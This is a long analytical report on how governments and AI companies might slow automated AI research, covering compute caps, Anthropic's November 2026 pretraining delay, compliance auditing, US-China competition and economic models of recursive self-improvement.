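Staff are harder to reassign than chips. A chip can start serving customers soon after it finishes an experiment, but an engineer who is very good at speeding up training runs may be a mediocre safety researcher. Serving more customers also brings in revenue, which makes the plan easier for companies to accept. But companies can use that revenue to buy chips for later research, so moving resources might only postpone some of the research.

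The plan is vague about how officials would persuade a reluctant company. IFP suggests that the center could sign contracts directly with companies, for instance to subsidize computing power for their alignment teams. It leaves open whether the government should try to influence where the freed resources go. IFP would give the center at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184, and expects that a real response would require substantially more. If no one can decide quickly, officials could spend months in meetings after a threshold is crossed while research continues to speed up.

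### A halt

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI companies to stop research as soon as possible. He hopes this would gain time and convince China that the US is serious, so that the two countries could negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and that people would lose great benefits in medicine and science. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, a delay of a few months would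 do little to prevent a loss of control, though it could still give hospitals time to fix their computers.

A halt could also backfire when it ends. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute would be followed by a burst of progress only if the limit ended suddenly and companies could catch up with where they would have been. If a company's stock of chips tripled during a one-year halt, for example, it could start a training run three times as large on the day the halt ended. Lifting the limit in stages would reduce this danger, but the rule would have to set out the stages in advance.

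### Telling customers from research agents

A cap that covers only training and experiments would not limit the compute used to run automated researchers. These are trained models, so running them counts as inference, as does answering customers' questions. A company could cut its experiments, classify the rest of its chips as "inference", and use many of them to run research agents.

The effect could be large enough to cancel the slowdown from the cap. In the example above, the cut in experiments slows research to 58% of its original speed. If the company used its spare chips to run enough agents to raise its effective labour 2.7-fold, research would return to its original speed under Greenblatt's formula.

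Larsen and Dean would separate external inference, which serves customers, from internal inference. Internal agents that design experiments or write training code would count towards the cap, as would the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. Internal inference for safety work wouldn't count unless it also had a significant effect on capabilities.

To apply these categories, the company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which model it used, whether its output was used in training, and each research job it launched. Customer conversations that the company later used as training data would also count as capabilities work, even though customers had paid for them.

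Contractors could still make it hard to tell internal use from external use. Suppose a company pays a startup to improve its training code, and the startup buys access to the company's best model like any other customer. The work looks external in the logs, but it speeds up the company's own research. Some customers also have agreements that the company will keep no transcripts, so it is harder to see what they did.

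Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because missing a research project does more harm than counting a harmless one by mistake. They would worry less about activities that need little computing power. This is sensible for training runs but riskier for agents, which may find a clever idea with little computing power. They point out that counting everything an AI company does could avoid most disputes. But the company would then get no credit for moving chips to safety research or customers, and such moves are the main purpose of IFP's plan.

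### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Anthropic has tried mild versions of several of these responses. In November, the same month it decided it had crossed its own threshold for speed, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

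As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models' capabilities. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Lifland reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays the pretraining run but continues its research, so staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models and apply what they learn to the larger run. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this effect on dangerous capabilities.

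The table compares this with the group's other estimates. For the 14-day wait, the group assumes that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, it generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
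| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | A very rapid, AI-driven rise in capabilities | About a year |

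*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results for superintelligence, including a 37-day delay from the shorter wait. But it also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't independent confirmation. All of these figures depend on how much each new model speeds up research, which nobody has measured well.

The two-to-three-day estimate could also be too low or too high for reasons that have little to do with research speed. Anthropic's delay might postpone a dangerous capability by nearly six weeks if the delayed model would have been the first to have it, but might not postpone it at all if OpenAI or Google would have developed it first.

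In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose its place in the race by pausing that long, without making the world much safer from the next dangerous capability. But if research catches up as quickly as Lifland estimates, the pause would set Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

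Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, sharply criticizes the 14-day wait. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches extreme capabilities. Even if all research stopped during every wait, six waits would total only 84 days.

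He is right that 14 days would do little to slow development. But the delay to pretraining is also meant to get better security in place before the model exists. In six weeks, 100 people can do about 12 person-years of work, which could matter a lot if it fixes a vulnerability that thieves would have used. The wait also gives Anthropic practice with a required delay that a government might later lengthen, and Lifland welcomes it partly for that reason.

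### Rivals and the lead over China

Anthropic's measures bind only Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails, but that doesn't delay any competing model. A national rule would bind Anthropic's competitors in the US, but not those in China.

IFP puts the US lead over China at about eight months. If China kept its present pace and US companies slowed to half of theirs, the lead would last 16 months. If US companies stopped completely, it would last eight. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing the US may also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. If China's pace dropped to 80% of its present level as a result, and US companies moved at half speed, the lead would last nearly 27 months.

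Amodei and IFP would both lengthen the lead with tighter export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports, on chipmaking equipment, exports of advanced chips, and tracking where chips end up. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of US models could add about seven months to the lead. IFP thinks such policies might, in the best case, extend it to more than two years. The theft of a leading model's weights could very quickly eliminate much of that lead.

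Others think the number of months matters less than the number of chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage in AI computing power at nine to one. He argues that as AI does more of the research, chips increasingly run the AI researchers as well as the experiments, so the US could slow down now and still be able to go faster later.

One objection to a strict cap is that China might pool its computing power while the US can't. Suppose the US has nine times as much computing power as China, and both use 66% of it for research. If the US cut its share to 20%, it would have about 2.7 times as much research compute as China. But if four US companies split that compute equally, each would have about two thirds as much as a single pooled Chinese project. A strict cap is much safer for the US if US companies can share safety work, or if China accepts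 a limit too.

Even a large US lead in chips wouldn't permanently prevent China from acquiring a dangerous capability. IFP estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may fall at least tenfold a year. At that rate, and with access to the same methods, a country with a tenth of the chips could match today's best US models in about a year.

IFP therefore wants the US to use the AI risk talks it began with China in September 2026 to develop joint guidelines for automated research and discuss how to check compliance. This would require much less of either government than a limit on research. There is some precedent, since companies from both countries signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that frontier AI's dependence on a very specific chip supply chain provides some leverage, but is still pessimistic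 about international restraint.

### Could the companies agree among themselves?

American companies might try to agree on a limit without waiting for Congress, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some coordination that would help with pacing is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Customers might sue, for example, arguing that companies that agree to slow down together are depriving them of better products.

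A company is generally free to slow down for its own reasons, and publicly saying that everyone should slow down isn't obviously an agreement. But the risk of a lawsuit could make executives more careful about discussing a shared limit, which is a problem because none of them wants to slow down alone.

IFP proposes antitrust protection only for sharing intelligence about threats, such as Chinese companies copying US models. This protection would not cover an agreement to slow down research.

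The legal risk probably depends on the type of agreement. Companies that all let the same outside body measure their progress would face less risk than companies that promised one another to cut research by half. A limit set by law would carry even less risk, because each company would be obeying the government rather than its competitors.

### What inspectors can check

IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce a limit within the US. It thinks a reliable international agreement made today would need large-scale inspections or data centre closures. More targeted methods exist, but none is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them.

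Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre they know about and measure how much electricity it uses. IFP hopes that the pattern of power use, recorded by meters, could also show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Another method is to re-run a small sample of the work automatically and check whether the results match the company's records. This might reveal that a company declared a weather model but trained something else.

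None of these methods can establish the purpose of a training run. A re-run can confirm that the declared code produced the declared result, but the same code might train a model to find security flaws for defenders to fix or for attackers to exploit. Records of power use are even less informative, because a run to make a model safer can look just like a run to make it more capable.

The auditing plan for compute caps tries to get at purpose by sampling projects. In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies publish their use of computing power every two weeks. Each disclosure would describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If a fraction *f* of that computing power secretly goes to capabilities research, the chance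 that at least one such project appears among *n* samples is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a tenth of the computing power is misused, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 30 samples will show it. The chance falls to about 45% if a fiftieth is misused, but rises to about 91% over four such disclosures. An auditor would still have to recognize the misuse, and a company that wanted to cheat would give the project an innocent description.

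Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't withstand companies that had a strong incentive to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, or 40% more than a 15% cap allows.

Waiting periods need similar records, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. An auditor may have a new model's fingerprint and the date the wait ends, but the company could still run the model on unmonitored chips.

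Human evaluators are probably better than meters for determining the purpose of a training run. Evaluators who work inside a company can read the plans for a run and ask the staff what they hope to get from it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. These evaluators can miss things or come to depend on the company's goodwill, and outsiders may see little of their evidence, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. China is also unlikely to welcome American evaluators into its laboratories. IFP describes an alternative that would first require both sides to trust an AI system. The system would inspect the sensitive records, report only whether the company had kept to the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

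IFP would test such methods in a contest. Teams would get small clusters of chips, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that someone else had cheated. The contest should expose weaknesses before governments rely on the methods, but it can't help with data centres that inspectors don't know about. IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for those using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, informants, and records of where chips were sold.

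## Why do experts disagree about how far automation can go?

The value of slowing automated research depends on how fast it would otherwise go. Some experts expect AI to make years of progress in months, while others expect little acceleration even from full automation. They are often answering different questions: whether AI can do every research task, whether that would speed up progress much, and whether the speedup would then lead to further speedups. Someone can expect full automation next year and little acceleration from it without contradiction, for instance because they think the supply of chips limits the rate of progress.

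Loose vocabulary hides these differences. In a research note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development. In that sense, it began long ago. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help.

### How improvement could feed itself

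In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that this may not happen if improvements become harder to find.

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. They improve the efficiency of their own algorithms, so that they need less computing power for a given ability. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. But the systems find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes *h* times as much work as the one before. The returns parameter is then

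$$r = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln h}$$

*r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If *h* is 2, *r* is 1, and the extra research exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. The table uses invented numbers for two companies whose first doubling takes a year.

| | Each doubling takes 1.5 times the work (*r* ≈ 1.7) | Each doubling takes 3 times the work (*r* ≈ 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
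| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |

With *r* at 1.7, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. That can't happen, because the company would first run out of something the model doesn't include, such as data or possible improvements. With *r* at 0.63, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

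Even so, a company with a low *r* could have a very fast year. If full automation suddenly gave it ten times as much research effort, each time listed in the right-hand column would shrink to a tenth. The company would get two doublings in the first three months, which is eight times the old pace, but the seventh doubling would take nearly 14 months. It would cross the common fivefold threshold without any self-sustaining growth, and hospitals would have lost much of their time to prepare.

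### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists wrote the formal version of this argument. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first measures how much research effort (*R*) grows as AI capability (*C*) rises, and the second measures how much capability grows as algorithmic efficiency (*A*) rises. In the simple model above, their product is 1, so only *r* remains.

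Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use Epoch AI's data to put *ε*<sub>C,A</sub> at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than roughly 15% (*ε*<sub>R,C</sub> above 1/6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score has increased engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. On these numbers, the feedback loop in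 which AI speeds up AI research is too weak to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

Plausible changes to the inputs can reverse the answer. The tripling of efficiency covers only pretraining, and the economists also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all of training. That would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the required gain to about 7% a point, below the 9%. If research effort has instead been growing fivefold a year, as it might now that companies run so many research agents, the required gain rises to about 23%.

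The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the fourfold gain, each recent point was worth about 19%. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note. The calibration is more useful for showing what to measure than as evidence that the loop is still weak.

### Would scarce chips hold research back?

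Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Linch (2026) observes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the physicists at Los Alamos wouldn't have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

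How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often write research speed as

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *L* is labour, *C* is computing power for experiments, and a higher *ρ* means that one can more easily replace the other. Suppose AI multiplies labour by 100 and the company gets no more chips. Research goes about twice as fast if *ρ* is −1, ten times if it is close to 0, and 30 times if it is 0.5. (Greenblatt's formula has *ρ* at 0, with slightly different weights.)

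*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how easily labour and chips can replace each other, using ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Its basic model implies that they can replace each other fairly well, but a version that assumes useful experiments must grow along with the largest models implies that they can't. This assumption is central because some improvements help only in very large models, so a company that stopped adding chips might find better methods it couldn't fully use.

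Others reply that better researchers waste fewer chips, because they can catch bugs before a run starts, test more ideas on small models and stop bad experiments early. A company with better AI also earns more and can buy more chips, and the world's AI computing capacity is already growing about 3.3-fold a year. Scarce chips are a good reason to doubt runaway growth within weeks, but a much weaker reason to doubt that growth could triple.

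### The last human task

If people still do 10% of the original work at their old speed, Amdahl's law limits research to ten times its old speed.

Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training it is good at, and progress then stalls on the parts it is not good at. They also report that agents' contributions to optimizing algorithms may quickly reach diminishing returns.

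But this limit disappears as companies automate the remaining tasks. Cutting the human share from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. If that is how research works, the measured acceleration could stay modest for years and then jump when AI learns the last few tasks. For people who set thresholds, such a jump is more worrying than a steady rise because the early figures would give them little warning.

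Whitfill and Cunningham list shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the things that could make an acceleration lose momentum, but they don't think the evidence for any of them is overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Can AI judge what is worth trying?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of weak research judgement. The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and separate credits for experiments. The original researchers graded the results as conference reviewers. The agents did all the engineering without help but scored 2 out of 6 on one paper and 1 out of 6 on the other, both clear rejections.

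The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed directions much like those the researchers had taken, but rejected them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. Within ten hours they gave up their most ambitious aims, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

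Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were marking AI-written work. Some of the failures, such as losing track of time, may be easy to fix with training. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and planned to repeat the test with newer models. The test is still much better evidence about open-ended research than a benchmark with a fixed score.

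Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that AI research needs less of this judgement than people think. He accepts that mathematicians need more than proofs, because they want to understand things, but AI companies mostly want methods that work. AI recently solved famous problems in mathematics through great persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields, and these strengths may be enough to find such methods. He cites a researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

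This is a good argument for well-defined problems, but hindsight makes the transformer example look easier than it was. Someone in 2015 would have had to pick the right combination from a great many. If one in five of a good researcher's experiments works, but only one in twenty of an agent's, the agent needs four times as much computing power per success. Weak judgement therefore makes a shortage of chips worse.

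### From checkable tasks to messy ones

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes many recent gains in coding and mathematics to a training method that rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check. He thinks the gains are real but don't show progress in the other abilities a system would need to improve itself. He also compares a closed loop of AI agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Agents with the same training tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas, so something has to supply variety.

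Even in programming, work can pass the tests without being good enough to use. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its series of informal research updates, that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that learning methods tend to be general even if researchers find them through narrow tests. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images too. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming. Patel also thinks researchers can check general progress directly, for example by measuring how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

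One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that choosing a measure AI can't game is most of the work. Companies seem to have had this trouble with benchmarks. Patel's historical examples show that a method can spread from one field to another, but people had to notice which methods would.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for both outcomes by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without the broad ones. That would disappoint investors but still be unsafe. Breaking into a computer is also easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so a narrow acceleration could include one of the capabilities defenders fear most.

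### Scepticism about what follows

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, is sceptical mainly about the consequences of automating AI research. He says in his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), that recursive self-improvement "is achievable in the lab". But he thinks the term could mean anything from "glorified hyperparameter search", the automated tuning that engineers have long used, to replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects the near-term version to improve speed and efficiency much more than creativity, which is harder to check.

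Narayanan treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which guarantees another. Factories took 40 years to reorganise around electricity, and he expects workplaces to take decades to adapt to AI. Clinical trials of a new medicine can take 10 to 15 years, regardless of its inventor's ability. His team found that AI agents' reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose sharply. He describes his ideas about creativity as hypotheses and wants people to test them. He accepts that self-improvement could be a break with the past that his framework doesn't cover.

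Narayanan and Patel therefore disagree less about the next year inside AI companies than about what happens afterwards. Narayanan's case is persuasive for jobs and economic growth, where people have to change how they work. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because attackers don't need permission to use a new tool and slow institutional change is a large part of why hospitals are vulnerable.

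### Forecasts of full automation

People who expect full automation soon have changed their forecasts a lot this year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

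Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a little more cautious. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expects a model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, but thinks this may be harder for the most advanced models because they are expensive and require many people's work.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, in METR's *Notes* | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
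| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI able to build its successor without help | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |

Kwa's 2032 forecast comes from a deliberately simple model with eight parameters. METR's *Notes* contain no revision of it up to mid-November, although METR's findings at Anthropic have since led others to expect automation sooner. It is therefore best read as predating that evidence. The milestones also differ. AI could do 99% of the tasks while people still do the 1% that involves deciding which research is worth doing.

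All of these dates rely on awkward extrapolations. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by estimating how often the gain above normal speed doubles. A 1.5-fold speedup, for example, becomes twofold, then threefold, then fivefold. In Mowshowitz's account of METR's assessment, Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads far beyond the few months they cover, and gets nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

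METR's assessment influenced several of the November forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the errors were underestimates, which sceptics should also take into account. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's staff were surprised by its findings.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) is one of the few studies to survey both AI specialists and general forecasters about these disagreements. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

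The main question was whether any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times as fast. The study measured progress in effective compute, which is how much more computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model with the older model's algorithms.

| | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
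|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removed most of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat people at day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. The groups disagreed again under a stronger condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

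The superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a halving of world energy use within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. There were so few participants that one or two could change these medians a lot, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

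AI has since beaten people on many research tasks that take a day to a week, as both groups expected, but it failed the open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues set. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. That is closer to a threefold acceleration than an 8% forecast might suggest, though the study used a different measure and an earlier baseline. The deadline is also tight: if the two years must end before 2029, they must begin by January 2027, and a first year at twice the old pace would have to be followed by a second at four times the old pace.

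### Disagreements that evidence could soon settle

Several of these disputes concern facts that companies or outside researchers could establish within about a year:

- **Research judgement.** Researchers can repeat the test on unpublished papers with newer models and many more papers. If agents start to produce work that the original researchers would accept, the case for weak judgement loses its best evidence.
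- **The need for chips.** Companies could give teams different amounts of staff and computing power at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.
- **The strength of the loop.** Companies could publish how much they spend on research staff, experiments and AI agents, and how fast their algorithms improve. Economists could then replace the weakest guesses in the 15% and 9% figures.
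- **Transfer to messy work.** Evaluators can check whether gains on automatically graded tasks also appear in work that people have to judge, such as code that maintainers would accept.
- **A burst or a lasting acceleration.** Another year of data on Anthropic's pace, alongside its growth in staff and chips, would help to show whether the loop is strengthening or has hit a bottleneck.

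## Could an agreed threshold narrow the disagreement?

IFP suggests that an agreed threshold could narrow some of the disagreement over pacing. It argues that some disputes arise because people differ on how much of the research AI could ever take over and how much that could speed up progress, so concrete thresholds "might allow for different camps to reach positive-sum compromises", which leave each side better off by its own reckoning.

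People who disagree about how fast AI progress will go could both accept the fivefold threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose without changing their minds. Someone who thinks progress can't possibly go five times as fast as before gives up almost nothing by accepting restrictions that start at that speed, while someone who expects it to happen within two years gets restrictions when they matter most.

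### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on a forecast

People with very different forecasts have already agreed on some policies. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. The two groups describe where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025.

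Their forecasts still differed widely. The *AI 2027* group's median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet both groups wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that a secret burst of AI-driven progress would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

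This agreement on policy is real, but it was easy to reach because audits and expertise are useful even if AI research never speeds up, and none of the policies in the essay would make a company slow down. The closest the essay comes to a threshold is a statement about beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

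People can also share a forecast and want opposite policies. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks AI companies are getting closer to fully autonomous self-improvement. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), he calls it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The computer scientist Jeff Clune also expects people to build self-improving AI, and has co-founded a company to build it. Better predictions about automation wouldn't settle their disagreement, so IFP's argument doesn't apply to them.

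### A deal between a sceptic and a worried person

Suppose a sceptic gives AI research a 5% chance of crossing some threshold in the next few years, and a worried person gives it 60%. At first they agree about everything else. Unrestricted research that crosses the threshold does $100 billion of harm. A limit on research costs $30 billion in delayed benefits no matter when it starts, and it prevents all the harm if it starts immediately.

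A conditional limit starts only if research crosses the threshold. The monitoring it requires costs $1 billion whether or not the limit starts, and because the limit starts later, it does not prevent $10 billion of the harm. All these numbers are invented. The table gives expected values in billions of dollars.

| Person | Rule | Harm avoided | Cost of the rule | Total cost, including remaining harm |
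|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic (5%) | None | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Sceptic (5%) | Immediate limit | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Sceptic (5%) | Conditional limit | 4.5 | 2.5 | **3** |
| Worried person (60%) | None | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Worried person (60%) | Immediate limit | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Worried person (60%) | Conditional limit | 54 | 19 | **25** |

For the sceptic, the conditional limit costs $2.5 billion, which is $1 billion for monitoring plus 5% of $30 billion. Adding 5% of the remaining $10 billion of harm brings the total to $3 billion. Both people do best with the conditional limit, although their estimates of the probability that it will ever apply differ by a factor of twelve.

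If *p* is a person's estimate of the chance of crossing, they prefer the conditional limit to both alternatives when

$$\frac{m}{H - R - K} < p < \frac{K - m}{K + R}$$

where *m* is the cost of monitoring, *H* is the harm without a limit, *R* is the harm that gets through before a conditional limit starts, and *K* is the cost of the limit itself. With the numbers above, anyone whose estimate lies between about 1.7% and 72.5% would take the deal. This wide range is the best case for IFP's argument.

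The deal also depends on what each side would get without it. If Congress will never pass an immediate limit, the worried person's alternative to the conditional limit is no rule at all, which costs $60 billion, so they should accept much worse terms. The sceptic also has a reason to be flexible. IFP warns that if serious risks appear and nobody has a plan, public pressure could produce draconian measures. If the sceptic sees a 10% chance that having no deal leads to a hasty $30 billion limit, its expected cost rises from $5 billion to $7.5 billion.

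### How the deal breaks

The deal fails if the sceptic thinks fast progress would do no net harm even if it happened. To this sceptic, having no rule costs nothing, while the conditional limit costs $2.5 billion. Evidence that research is speeding up would strengthen the sceptic's opposition, because the rule's expected cost would rise, reaching $31 billion if a crossing became certain. The sceptic would still expect the rule to prevent no net harm. A speed threshold can't resolve this disagreement, because the two people disagree about what fast research does to the world.

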